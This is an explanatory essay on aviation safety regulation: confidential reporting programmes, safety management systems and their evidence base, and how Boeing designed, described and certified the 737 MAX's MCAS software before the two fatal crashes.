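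These protections do not cover wilful misconduct. They also do not cover a manifest and serious disregard of an obvious risk combined with a profound failure to take the care that the situation plainly required. That failure must also have caused foreseeable damage or seriously compromised safety. An ordinary lapse, even a careless one, should fall well short of this. But the regulation might not have kept the Schiphol controllers out of court. Delta's pilots had seen the 747 themselves, so the authorities did not need a controller's report to learn of the incident.

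### The case against protecting reporters

Critics object that people can escape responsibility under these programmes by confessing first. The Office of Inspector General began its audit after a complaint about a death at El Paso, Texas, on January 16, 2006. A contract mechanic died while looking for an oil leak as two pilots ran the engine. The pilots filed an ASAP report within 24 hours, and the committee accepted it. The FAA's representative on the committee, a former pilot for the same airline, later gave the airline and the union a confidential statement from the inspector who had complained.

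That inspector thought the pilots had been reckless. The committee found that they had not intentionally disregarded safety, and the pilots received letters of warning. The NTSB gave the committee's view some support by listing two contributing factors: the airline's inadequate training of contract mechanics and the airport's failure to publicize its limits on running engines near the terminal. But the committee had accepted the case before anyone had established the cause.

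Immunity lets few people escape punishment when a report is the only evidence of an error, because without the report the FAA would have had nobody to punish. In El Paso the authorities already knew about the death and were bound to investigate. The inspector general therefore wanted ASAPs to refuse reports about any accident, as NASA does. The FAA replied that employees trusted the programme and might be more candid in an ASAP report than in an interview with federal investigators. It added that a committee could correct a hazard before a long investigation ended. The inspector general answered that aviation professionals have a duty to be candid with investigators. This seems optimistic about people who could lose their licences, though the FAA had said only that they might be more candid in an ASAP report. The FAA's 2020 rules define recklessness and intentional conduct more clearly than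 the old ones, but still don't list accidents among the grounds for refusing a report.

The complaint about secrecy is harder to answer. Airlines' confidentiality rules kept even the inspector general from learning how many other accidents the committees had accepted. One airline's employees filed 310 reports in a quarter, yet the summary that reached FAA headquarters listed three safety improvements and did not describe the other reports. Problems such as altitude errors and misused checklists came up quarter after quarter. The FAA agreed to improve these summaries and develop a central database, but maintained that NASA's system and ASIAS already let it look for trends.

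Denmark's experience in 1997 suggests that people would file fewer reports if the raw reports were published. But airlines could disclose much more without naming anyone. NASA's public database already omits names, and the Danish regulator publishes an anonymized annual analysis. An unusual event may still identify a crew, so some accounts would have to stay private. Airlines also have their own reasons for secrecy. When Denmark published its first figures, most of the media focused on how unsafe Danish aviation seemed, and Naviair warned in its account for EUROCONTROL that the safest companies would at first look the most dangerous because they had obtained the most reports.

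## Safety management systems in law and practice

A company that runs an Aviation Safety Action Program can reject its committee's recommendations as long as the programme records the reason. A safety management system (SMS) is harder for managers to ignore, because it makes named people responsible for finding and controlling hazards and one executive answerable for the results. International standards require every airline that flies between countries to have an SMS, and US manufacturers and charter operators must have one by May 2027. But researchers have found little evidence about how much an SMS improves safety.

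### Four components and one executive

The US requirements are in Part 5 of the federal aviation regulations. The current text, *Safety Management Systems* in the eCFR, defines a hazard as a condition or object that could foreseeably cause or contribute to an accident or incident, and risk as the predicted severity of a hazard's effect combined with the likelihood of that effect.

Under the first of the four components, safety policy, the company sets safety objectives, commits resources to them, tells employees how to report hazards and says what conduct it will discipline. Safety risk management is the process of studying an operation, finding its hazards and controlling them. A company must do this whenever it introduces or changes a system or writes a new operating procedure. Before using a proposed control, it must judge whether the control would make the risk acceptable.

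Safety assurance means checking that the controls work, through audits, investigations, routine monitoring and a confidential reporting system for employees. If the company finds a new hazard or a control that isn't working, it must return to risk management. Safety promotion covers training and communication, including telling employees why a procedure has changed.

The accountable executive must have final authority over the company's operations and control its money and staff. This person signs the safety policy, regularly reviews the company's safety performance and directs action when it falls short. Other managers can run the system day to day, but the executive remains ultimately responsible. Without this rule, a safety manager could find a hazard but have no budget to fix it, while the people with the budget could say that safety was someone else's job.

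### One hazard from start to finish

Suppose an airline makes 10,000 landings a month. Its pilots must have the aircraft stable by 1,000 feet above the runway, which means lined up, at landing speed and descending at a normal rate. Otherwise they must abandon the landing and try again, which is called going around. A crew that lands from an unstable approach is more likely to touch down too fast or too far along the runway and run off the end.

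Flight recorders show that unstable approaches have risen from 200 a month to 300. Nearly all the increase comes from one airport, where the airline makes 900 landings a month and unstable approaches have gone from 36 to 135. Pilots explain why in their confidential reports. To fit in more arrivals, controllers have started asking crews to fly at 180 knots until five miles from the runway. The aircraft reaches 1,000 feet about three miles out, so the crew has about 45 seconds to slow to 140 knots while descending.

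The safety team now rates the risk. Part 5 requires a method for deciding which risks are acceptable but doesn't prescribe a scale, so this airline scores severity and likelihood from 1 to 5 and multiplies them. A score of 10 or more is unacceptable, and a score of 5 to 9 needs a senior manager's written acceptance. The team rates the severity of a runway overrun at 4. Likelihood is 3 for an event expected once every 1 to 10 years, and 2 for an event expected once every 10 to 100 years.

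Despite the rule about going around, crews at this airport land from eight out of every nine unstable approaches. That is now 120 risky landings a month, or 1,440 a year. The team guesses that one in 10,000 of these landings will end in an overrun, so it expects an overrun about every seven years. The score is 4 × 3 = 12, which is unacceptable.

The result depends heavily on that guess. If the true figure were one in 20,000, the airline would expect an overrun every 14 years, the score would be 8, and a manager could accept the risk without changing anything. An airline is unlikely to know such a figure to within a factor of two.

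As a control, the airline tells its crews to refuse any speed above 160 knots within eight miles of the runway, and explains why. It also tells the controllers about the hazard, because Part 5 requires a company to notify outside organizations that could help address it. The team predicts that unstable approaches will fall to 45 a month, or 5%, which would lower the score to 8. The director of flight operations accepts the remaining risk in writing.

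The airline uses the monthly number of unstable approaches at this airport as its indicator and sets the threshold for action at 63, or 7% of approaches. If the true rate were 5%, chance alone would produce 63 or more in fewer than one month in a hundred. The airline records 47 unstable approaches in the first month, 58 in the second and 99 in the third.

The control has failed, so the team has to assess the hazard again. New reports from pilots show that crews who refuse the higher speed lose their place in the queue and are delayed by about ten minutes, so crews who are running late accept it. A reminder to follow the rule would probably do little, because the timetable gives crews a reason to break it.

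The accountable executive, unlike the safety manager, can change the timetable. The executive moves flights out of the airport's busiest hour, adds ten minutes to their scheduled time and persuades the controllers to ask for a lower speed. Unstable approaches return to 36 a month.

| Stage | Unstable approaches per month | Landed anyway | Expected overruns | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rise | 36 | 32 | One in 26 years | 8 |
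| After the rise | 135 | 120 | One in 7 years | 12 |
| Predicted with the first control | 45 | 40 | One in 21 years | 8 |
| Third month of the first control | 99 | 88 | One in 9 years | 12 |
| After the executive's changes | 36 | 32 | One in 26 years | 8 |

The airline could report this as a success even though eight out of nine crews still land when they should go around. The indicator doesn't measure those landings, so the managers who review it each month may never discuss them.

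### How the rules spread

Safety management systems began outside aviation. Thomas's *A Systematic Review of the Effectiveness of Safety Management Systems* (2012), written for the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), traces them to a change in how governments regulated dangerous work. Inspectors had mostly checked whether companies obeyed detailed rules. In the 1970s Britain's Robens Committee argued that managers should take responsibility for the risks their companies created. Disasters such as the explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform led other regulators to take the same approach. These regulators collected what looked like good practices and required companies to adopt them together. Thomas suggests that the modern safety management system could be called an arbitrary collection of activities.

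In 2013, ICAO gathered its own requirements into Annex 19 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on international aviation. The annex divides the same four components into twelve elements. It covers international airlines and the companies that maintain their aircraft, as well as manufacturers, air traffic services, airports and some flight schools. ICAO's Safety Management Manual explains how to meet the requirements but is only guidance.

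The latest changes to the annex have applied since November 26, 2026. ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025) extends the SMS requirement to certified heliports, to operators of remotely piloted aircraft certified for international flights, and to the companies that maintain those aircraft. Each company must now describe its system and identify where it depends on other organizations. In the invented example, the company would have had to consider the controllers' role before the problem arose. Governments must also periodically assess companies' systems and monitor their safety performance. Previously, ICAO only recommended that governments review that performance.

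Few companies will have changed their practices by that date. Governments have to write the new standards into national law, and they can notify ICAO that their rules will differ. ICAO expected companies to need one to two years to update their procedures and two to five to change how they measure performance. It planned to publish a fifth edition of the manual in late 2025 to help them.

In the United States, the FAA started a voluntary safety management system (SMS) programme in 2007. Congress ordered the agency in 2010 to make airlines adopt an SMS, and the FAA issued the rule in 2015. Airlines have had to comply since 2018, according to Carey's *FAA Extends Timeline For SMS Compliance*. The FAA's *Airport Safety Management System* (2023) extended the requirement to certain airports.

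After the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020, which directed the FAA to extend the safety management system requirement to manufacturers. The FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (2024) did so, and added charter, commuter and air tour operators on the agency's own initiative. The FAA uses the example of a badly calibrated tool on an assembly line to show why manufacturers should be included. An airline's pilots notice small, repeated problems with the flight controls, and the airline tells the manufacturer. The manufacturer traces the fault to the tool, corrects it and warns every operator whose aircraft might have the same defect.

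| Organization | What it must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Existing airlines | Update their SMS to meet the 2024 rule | May 28, 2025 |
| Existing charter, commuter and air tour operators | Put an SMS in place and declare compliance | May 28, 2027 |
| Existing manufacturers of aircraft, engines and propellers | Submit a plan to the FAA | November 28, 2024 |
| The same manufacturers | Put the SMS in place | May 28, 2027 |
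| New charter, commuter and air tour operators | Have an SMS | When they begin operating |
| New manufacturers | Put an SMS in place | 36 months after submitting their plan |

Many small operators still have a lot to do before the May 2027 deadline. In *Not Just a Date on the Calendar*, Rodrigues (2026) counts about 1,848 charter and commuter operators and several hundred air tour operators that must meet it. In *VAI survey*, Hill (2026) reported in June that just under half of 77 respondents were compliant, while about a quarter had just begun or had not started. The sample was small, and operators that had ignored the rule may have been less likely to respond.

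The 2020 law also required a code of ethics stating that safety is the organization's highest priority. Congress wrote this requirement for manufacturers, but the FAA applied it to every company that must have an SMS. The code must cover managers and officers as well as ordinary employees.

The statement that safety is the highest priority cannot be literally true of a business, because an airline could avoid every crash by never flying, as the National Academies point out. They quote Paul O'Neill, who ran the aluminium company Alcoa and thought that safety should be a prerequisite and never a priority. Under that approach, a company would stop work that failed its safety standard, however profitable, and compete on everything else. The code could still be useful if it gave an engineer something to cite when arguing with a manager about a deadline. But the rule only requires companies to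 have a code, and the deadline won't move unless the executive who signed the code is willing to move it.

### Does an SMS prevent accidents?

Regulators adopted safety management systems (SMSs) mainly because experts believed they worked. Australia's aviation regulator told airlines that an effective SMS could reduce accidents, costs and insurance premiums, but cited no scientific evidence. In a review for the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, Thomas looked for such evidence.

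The search produced 2,009 articles, of which Thomas judged 37 relevant. Three of them concerned aviation and none concerned railways. Eighteen of the 37 relied entirely on what people said about safety at their own company. The same questionnaire often measured the quality of both the SMS and safety, so an optimistic manager could inflate both scores.

The other 19 studies used objective measures, such as accidents, injuries or observed behaviour. Fifteen of these examined injuries to workers, mostly in manufacturing, construction and chemicals, and most found benefits. In two of them, companies with a certified SMS had significantly lower accident rates, but well-run companies may be more likely to seek certification. Results also differed on which parts of an SMS mattered. A study of construction firms pointed to accident investigation, audits, subcontractor management and safety incentives,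 while a study of American manufacturers pointed to identifying hazards, tracking efforts to control them and promoting employees' health.

Only four of the objective studies addressed rare disasters, which an airline most needs to prevent. A European study found that scores from a standard audit of companies' safety management predicted neither injuries nor leaks of dangerous materials. In the British offshore oil industry, management commitment and attention to workers' health were associated with fewer accidents. An American study of several industries found no real relationship between everyday safety and catastrophic events. If that also holds in aviation, an airline cannot assume that fewer injuries among baggage handlers mean a lower risk of a crash.

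Thomas found one randomized trial, the kind of study best able to show cause and effect, but it did not measure whether safety outcomes improved. The report's opening summary says that an SMS "does appear to reduce accidents" in high-risk industries, but its discussion concludes that even the latest research could not adequately answer the question. The more cautious conclusion seems better supported, at least for aviation. Darby (2013), who covered the review for the Flight Safety Foundation in *SMS Under the Microscope*, asked whether the industry had oversold SMS.

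Some parts of an SMS hardly need a trial. Thomas compares them to parachutes, which nobody tests against a control group that jumps without them. A company that wants to avoid repeating an accident obviously has to find out what caused it. But airlines investigated accidents long before the law required an SMS. Regulators need to know how much the complete formal system adds, and they can't work that out from common sense.

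The evidence had not improved much by 2024. The FAA estimated that its new rule would cost $47.4 million a year, not counting the cost of fixing any hazards companies found. It did not quantify the benefits, but cited "anecdotal evidence" from companies in its voluntary programme. One company said its managers now took formal action within hours on high-risk problems and within 90 days on low-risk ones.

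The FAA also reviewed the 215 accidents that charter and commuter operators had between 2015 and 2019, in which 121 people died. It judged that an SMS could have mitigated 35 of them, all involving deaths or serious injuries. But the FAA was judging in hindsight and proposing the rule itself, and mitigating an accident may not mean preventing it. Still, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said in the agency's statement on the rule (2024) that it would make more operators use "proven strategies".

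The ATSB's newer *Safety study into the limitations in the application of safety management systems* is examining common weaknesses in airlines' systems, after several recent investigations found significant problems in how companies set them up and used them. The study may help airlines improve their systems, but it isn't designed to compare airlines that have an SMS with those that don't.

### Paper systems and paper inspections

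Thomas worried that an SMS could even make a company less safe. Managers keep adding components and rarely dare to remove one, but the safety budget is limited, so each new programme may take time and money from something more important. Nobody knows which components matter most.

An SMS creates paperwork. Under the eCFR text, a company must keep the results of its risk assessments for as long as the control remains relevant, the results of its safety checks for at least five years, and its safety communications for two. Some of these records are necessary. In the invented example, people needed to know what the team had predicted to see that the first control had failed. But managers can produce all these documents without changing how anybody works. A member of an expert panel on Boeing, quoted in Cantwell's *Hearing on FAA Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Expert Panel Report*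 (2024), compared the company's safety documents to a statute book given to a learner driver instead of the driver's manual.

The National Academies describe a "bureaucratic" stage of safety culture that many critics of SMS would recognize. At this stage, a safety officer collects statistics and writes standard procedures, but hardly anyone checks whether employees use or understand them. The company has many numerical indicators, but they may not measure the real risk. Employees report incidents and hear little back.

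A regulator can make this worse by inspecting an airline's documents instead of its flying. This happened in Canada, which began requiring airlines to have an SMS in 2005. In August 2013 a Buffalo Airways DC-3 took off overweight from Yellowknife, had an engine fire and crashed beside the runway, though nobody was hurt. Canada's Transportation Safety Board found that the airline's crews had not been calculating the aircraft's weight properly, and that neither the airline's SMS nor government inspectors had stopped this. The board criticized the regulator, Transport Canada, for concentrating on SMS processes almost to the exclusion of checking whether airlines obeyed the rules, and wanted inspectors to do both.

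An inspector who had watched the airline load a single flight might have noticed the problem, so the crash gives clear reason for concern about the new approach. But one crash doesn't show that inspectors missed more under the new approach than under the old one. A witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in evidence published by openparliament.ca, that two companies can often look the same on paper, and that how well an SMS works depends on the maturity of the company's safety culture.

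Inspectors find safety culture hard to judge. In 2020 the Department of Transportation's inspector general criticized the FAA for giving its inspectors no guidance on evaluating an airline's safety culture. An international group of regulators recommends using surveys, workshops and interviews. The FAA decided that these methods would take too many people and too much specialist knowledge for routine inspections. Instead, its researchers added prompts to the software inspectors already used, so that inspectors could record worrying behaviour. The National Academies thought this might be enough to catch surface signs of a weak culture.

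Defenders of SMS reply that a system existing only on paper doesn't meet the standard. The FAA (2026) tells its inspectors that an SMS must be part of how a company already runs its business, not a separate system. ICAO treats compliance with ordinary safety regulations as the foundation of an SMS, so inspectors have no reason to stop checking compliance. *SMS Evaluation Tool* (2012), from the regulators' group SM ICG, recommends that inspectors look for evidence that every element is effective as well as documented. The FAA also excuses operators with a single pilot who does all the safety work from many of the requirements, so that they don't have to communicate with themselves in writing.

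This is a fair answer to the charge that SMS rules demand only documents, but a less convincing defence of the results. Thomas cites a 2006 review of several industries where accidents had fallen less than expected after companies adopted such systems. Most practitioners still believed in SMS and concluded that the companies' systems were not effective. But if people call a system effective only when accidents fall, no accident record could be evidence against SMS. To test the idea, regulators would have to judge which systems were effective before comparing their accident records.

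Better inspection is possible but slow. At the invented airline, an inspector who read only the files would have found them in order even as the first control was failing. To find the problem, the inspector would have had to look at the recorder data and ask several pilots what happened when they refused the higher speed. FLYING reported that someone commenting on the 2024 rule on behalf of an FAA field office warned that the extra work would reduce safety oversight of operators. The FAA gave charter and air tour operators an extra year to comply, but its inspectors will still have roughly two thousand more systems to oversee.

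## The Boeing 737 MAX crashes and what investigators found about Boeing

In December 2015 Boeing agreed to adopt a safety management system as part of a settlement that ended 13 FAA investigations, many of them into the company's failure to correct known problems. Fifteen months later the FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft then crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people. In both crashes, the plane's nose was pushed down by flight control software that Boeing had left out of the pilots' manual.

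The fullest account of Boeing's role in the crashes is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after 18 months of interviews and an estimated 600,000 pages of records. They found that Boeing employees had noticed several of the software's dangers years before the first crash.

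### How MCAS worked

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position on the wing. The engines' size and position changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If that angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) so that the MAX would handle like earlier versions. The software lowered the nose by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small movable wing on the tail.

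The aircraft had two sensors to measure the angle of attack, one on each side of the fuselage, but MCAS acted on the reading from only one. If that reading was falsely high, events could unfold like this:

1. The false reading triggers MCAS, provided that the flaps are up and a pilot is flying by hand.
2. MCAS tilts the stabilizer for up to nine seconds or so, and the nose drops.
3. The pilot tilts the stabilizer back with a switch on the control wheel, which interrupts MCAS.
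4. Five seconds after the pilot releases the switch, MCAS starts again, because the sensor still reads too high.

The crew could stop the cycle by using two cutout switches to disconnect the stabilizer's electric motor, then turning the stabilizer by hand. Boeing expected pilots to work this out even if they had never heard of MCAS. Federal regulators assumed in their guidance that pilots would respond within four seconds.

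Boeing first designed MCAS for high speeds, where it could move the stabilizer by 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, the head of the MAX programme and its chief project engineer approved a version that also worked at low speeds, so that the plane would meet the FAA's requirements for handling near a stall. This version could move the stabilizer by 2.5 degrees, about four times as far. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if a component failed.

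Within hours of that approval, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' operations manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who agreed did not learn of the more powerful version until after the first crash. The House committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two decisions.

### Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian Airlines 302

On October 28, 2018, a mechanic in Denpasar, Indonesia, replaced the left sensor on a Lion Air MAX with a refurbished one. Indonesia's accident investigators later found that it was miscalibrated by about 21 degrees. On the next flight, to Jakarta, MCAS pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled against it. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit's spare seat, recognized the problem and told them to use the cutout switches, and they landed safely.

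The captain recorded several warning messages in the maintenance log but did not mention the moving stabilizer or the switches. As with TWA Flight 514, one crew had survived a hazard that the next crew did not know about, but here both crews flew the same aircraft. The next morning Lion Air Flight 610 took off with the same faulty sensor. MCAS activated more than 20 times, and about 12 minutes after take-off the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

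Boeing and the FAA sent pilots warnings in early November that did not name MCAS. The FAA had deleted a reference to it from a draft. Boeing described MCAS to airlines on November 10, after some had asked about it. In December the FAA estimated that without a fix the MAX could have 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, killing more than 2,900 people. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and said repeatedly that it lacked the data to justify grounding them.

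On March 10, 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 began giving false readings just after take-off from Addis Ababa, and MCAS triggered four times. Ethiopian investigators found that the crew had used the cutout switches, but could not turn the stabilizer by hand at the speed they were flying. MCAS moved it again after the power came back on. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people aboard. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had. It let the MAX return to service in November 2020, once Boeing had changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to act only once each time the angle rose too high.

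### What simulator training would have cost

Airlines that already flew 737s wanted their pilots to switch to the MAX after a short computer course, because simulator sessions are expensive and simulators were scarce. In December 2011 Boeing signed a contract with Southwest Airlines that promised a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million with Southwest alone.

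Boeing made avoiding simulator training a design objective for the MAX. It announced in July 2014 that pilots of the previous 737 would not need this training, two years before the FAA decided whether they would. In March 2017, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 wrote of a simulator requirement that the company "will not allow that to happen", and he later talked one airline out of voluntarily training its pilots in a simulator. The FAA approved a computer course that it thought pilots could finish in about two hours.

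This objective influenced how Boeing designed and described the aircraft's systems. In 2013 an engineer proposed adding synthetic airspeed, a calculated speed used to check the measured one. Managers refused because of the cost and because the system might have led to simulator training. At a meeting that June, employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system called Speed Trim. According to the minutes, emphasizing MCAS as a new function might mean "a greater certification and training impact".

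Boeing was also under pressure to finish on time. Managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room, and the head of the programme called it an "excitement generator". In 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours from the retesting of the MAX's electronics to save money. It isn't clear that those hours would have exposed the flaws in MCAS. The training objective is more closely connected to the crashes, since it gave Boeing a direct financial reason to play down MCAS.

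### Three warnings inside Boeing

In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing repeated this finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the House committee found no evidence that anyone shared it with the FAA, airlines or pilots. Boeing said no rule required it to share those documents.

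The chief project engineer told the committee that he too was unaware of the simulator result when he approved the more powerful MCAS, and that he did not know MCAS used a single sensor or could activate repeatedly. He said he had relied on the programme's engineers, although none of them formally reported to him.

The second warning came from unit members, the Boeing employees who perform certification work for the FAA. In December 2015, one of them asked by email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test flight in which MCAS had worked against the pilot, a unit member again raised the danger of false readings. Colleagues, particularly Boeing's test pilots, discounted the concern.

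Another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety problem. A colleague replied, "I don't think this is safety," except that a pilot could fight MCAS and gradually end up with the stabilizer badly out of position, which is what later happened on Flight 610. Boeing kept the single sensor, and the unit member who had raised the concerns in 2016 did not pass them to the FAA.

These engineers raised the right subject but, like the first officer of United 173, did not press it. They could have taken the concern to the person with the power to stop the design, who apparently never heard it.

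The third warning concerned the factory in Renton, Washington. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor there, wrote to the head of the 737 programme that schedule pressure was harming quality and that he was hesitant to put his family on a Boeing aircraft. They met five weeks later. Pierson testified that when he told the manager the military would have halted production over such problems, the manager replied, "The military is not a profit-making organization." Boeing continued to increase production after the meeting.

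Only Pierson's testimony supports that quotation. Rushed factory work also does not explain why MCAS activated on Flight 610, because the faulty sensor was a replacement from an outside repair shop. His case is better evidence of how Boeing's managers treated warnings than of what caused the crashes.

### The alert that did not work

The House committee accused Boeing of a "culture of concealment". Apart from MCAS, the most revealing example is the "AOA Disagree" alert, which was supposed to tell pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors gave different readings. The alert was standard equipment, but the software tied it to an optional display, so it failed to work on more than 80% of the fleet.

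Boeing complained to its software supplier about the faulty alert in August 2017. It then decided to postpone the fix until 2020, when it planned to introduce a new version of the MAX, and a unit member agreed to the delay. Staff prepared a notice for airlines but never sent it. A year later, Boeing gave Lion Air a manual that described the alert as though it worked. By the time of the first crash, Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft on which the alert did not work.

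The alert would not have stopped MCAS, and the FAA's acting head later said safety regulations did not require the alert. But it was part of the design the FAA had approved, so Boeing had to make it work. A crew or mechanic who saw the alert might have suspected the sensor sooner.

The committee accepted that Boeing had handled two problems appropriately. In March 2016, a test pilot accidentally shut down an engine because of a badly designed switch. Boeing eventually corrected the design, though a former employee said that some senior officials were reluctant to do so. In May 2017, Boeing suspended MAX flights because some engine parts might have been defective.

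### Certifying an employer's aircraft

The FAA must approve the design of a new aircraft before the aircraft can carry passengers in the United States. The FAA has too few engineers to check everything, so for more than fifty years it has delegated part of the work to people in the industry, as regulators in other countries do. Manufacturers' engineers often know an aircraft better than any government inspector could.

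Boeing does this work under an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) from the FAA and appoints ODA unit members from its own employees. For each delegated task, a unit member checks the design or test results against FAA rules and decides on the agency's behalf whether they comply. The FAA is supposed to review a selection of this work and keep new or safety-critical features for its own engineers. It then issues the certificate and remains responsible for it.

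A unit member therefore represents the FAA while Boeing pays their salary and supervises them. A unit member who demands another test may delay a project their colleagues and manager are working on, and that manager may later decide whether to promote them. Under the older system, individual designees dealt regularly with a contact at the FAA. The ODA programme, which the FAA created in 2005, put Boeing's managers and advisers between the unit members and the agency. This spared FAA staff many routine questions but made it harder for engineers to discuss their doubts with them.

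In November 2016, while the FAA was certifying the MAX, Boeing surveyed its unit members about "undue pressure". Of those who responded, 39% said they had perceived it and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee's summary doesn't give the number of respondents, but Boeing had about 1,500 unit members across all its aircraft in 2019. Those who responded may not have been typical, and the survey didn't measure how often pressure changed a decision. Even so, the 29% figure is a bad sign for any system that depends on people reporting problems.

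After the crashes, the FAA asked specialists from its own staff, NASA and other countries' aviation authorities to examine how it had certified the flight controls. Their report, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found signs of undue pressure on Boeing's unit members and faulted the FAA for using out-of-date procedures and sometimes breaking its own rules, according to Insurance Journal's *Global Safety Regulators Fault U.S., 'Undue Pressure' from Boeing* (2019).

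The FAA had too little involvement with MCAS and too little awareness of how it functioned to judge Boeing's work on it, according to *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (Polek, 2019). *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system* (Shepardson and Freed, 2019) reported that the documents the FAA received never assessed MCAS as a complete, integrated function. Different specialists could each examine one part without seeing what a false reading would do to the whole aircraft.

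The FAA delegated more of the MAX's certification to Boeing as the project went on. In 2013 Boeing had 28 of the 87 certification tasks, and by November 2016 it had 79 of 91. The FAA had at first kept safety documents on MCAS for itself, but later delegated those too. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing's unit had 24 engineers, or about one for every 60 unit members. The Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that the FAA had also let Boeing accept many of its own certification plans, which did not appear to be common practice with other companies.

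Some of the pressure would have remained even if the FAA had taken the work back. In a draft survey of the agency's safety staff in 2020, 49% of respondents believed that safety concerns would not be addressed, and 34% named fear of retribution as a reason employees don't report problems. The House committee also found that FAA managers overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour on the MAX's rudder cables and on lightning protection for the Boeing 787.

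### How much culture explains

Other explanations compete with culture, and comparing the two flights helps to separate them.

| Possible cause | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian Airlines 302 |
|---|---|---|
| Design | One false sensor reading triggered MCAS repeatedly | The same |
| Maintenance | A mechanic fitted a miscalibrated sensor, and the log omitted the remedy | No known technical trouble before the flight |
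| Pilots' knowledge of MCAS | Boeing had left it out of the manual | Boeing had described it to airlines, but the captain had reportedly not used the airline's MAX simulator |
| Captain's hours on 737s | More than 5,100 | More than 5,500 |
| First officer's hours on 737s | More than 4,200 | 207 |

Poor maintenance clearly contributed to the first crash. The mechanic offered photographs as proof of the sensor work, but the Indonesian investigators rejected them because they showed a different aircraft. The FAA later revoked the repair shop's certificate. No comparable evidence exists for the second crash. A whistleblower alleged that Ethiopian Airlines had a pattern of faulty repairs and false records, but did not show that either affected Flight 302.

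The pilots' role is more disputed. Indonesia's investigators listed the Lion Air crew's difficulty in managing the emergency, including how they communicated, as one of nine contributing factors. When Ethiopia published its final report in 2022, the NTSB agreed that MCAS belonged in the probable cause, but argued that a crew who followed the existing procedures could have recovered. The Denpasar crew had recovered, though they had a third pilot to help them.

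Better training might therefore have saved either flight. But Boeing had worked hard to keep that training short, and had designed the aircraft on the assumption that pilots would respond correctly within seconds. Chesley Sullenberger, who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, told the House committee that manufacturers should design aircraft without "inadvertent traps" before expecting pilots to handle emergencies.

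That leaves the design as the main cause common to both crashes. A company with an excellent safety culture can still make a design error, so a cultural explanation has to account for Boeing's failure to catch this one in the six years between the simulator test and the first crash. Commercial incentives partly explain that failure. Boeing stood to lose hundreds of millions of dollars over simulator training, so it had an obvious motive to call MCAS a minor addition, whatever its employees believed about safety.

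Money is a less convincing explanation for Boeing's silence about the AOA Disagree alert. Boeing had already written a notice and could have sent it at almost no cost, and the alert had no obvious bearing on the Southwest contract. The simulator result also stayed in internal documents for years, and even the chief project engineer missed it. Both cases look more like a habit of telling people only what the rules required, which is culture in the sense used here.

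The evidence that Boeing habitually mishandled engineers' doubts has serious weaknesses. The House committee investigated only Boeing's ODA, so it could not show that engineers elsewhere handled similar doubts better. Its staff also searched the records knowing that the planes had crashed. Engineers raise many questions about a new airliner, most of which presumably turn out to be harmless, and nobody has counted how many of those Boeing investigated properly.

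Regulation matters too. Both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with FAA rules. The committee replied that if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months, the rules needed to be fixed. Neither Boeing nor the FAA had classified MCAS as safety-critical, a classification that would have brought closer scrutiny. A stricter rule about single sensors might have prevented both crashes even if no one's beliefs had changed. Culture probably explains why the warnings achieved so little better than it explains why the flaw existed.

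### Boeing's account and the criminal case

Boeing initially defended its decisions, but its position has since changed a great deal. In January 2019, three months after the first crash, it told the FAA that its reasons for leaving MCAS out of training material were still valid and that MCAS did not affect flight safety. The San Mateo Daily Journal's *Families of plane crash victims ask US appeals court* reports that Boeing's lawyer Paul Clement said in court in February 2026 that the company "deeply regrets" the crashes, had taken "extraordinary steps" to improve its internal processes and had paid families substantial compensation. *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash* (Finn, 2026) reported in August that Naoise Connolly Ryan, whose husband died on Flight 302, later heard Boeing admit full responsibility for that crash in a public courtroom for the first time.

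The criminal case concerned deception, not the design. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had intentionally misled the FAA about the changes to MCAS. Boeing admitted responsibility for those acts, and the department agreed to defer the prosecution, according to the Fifth Circuit appeals court's decision in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026). In 2022 a Texas jury acquitted the former chief technical pilot, the only individual charged.

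In May 2024, four months after a door plug blew out of another MAX in flight, the department told the trial court that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to set up an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor did not approve the plea deal, Fortune (2025) reported.

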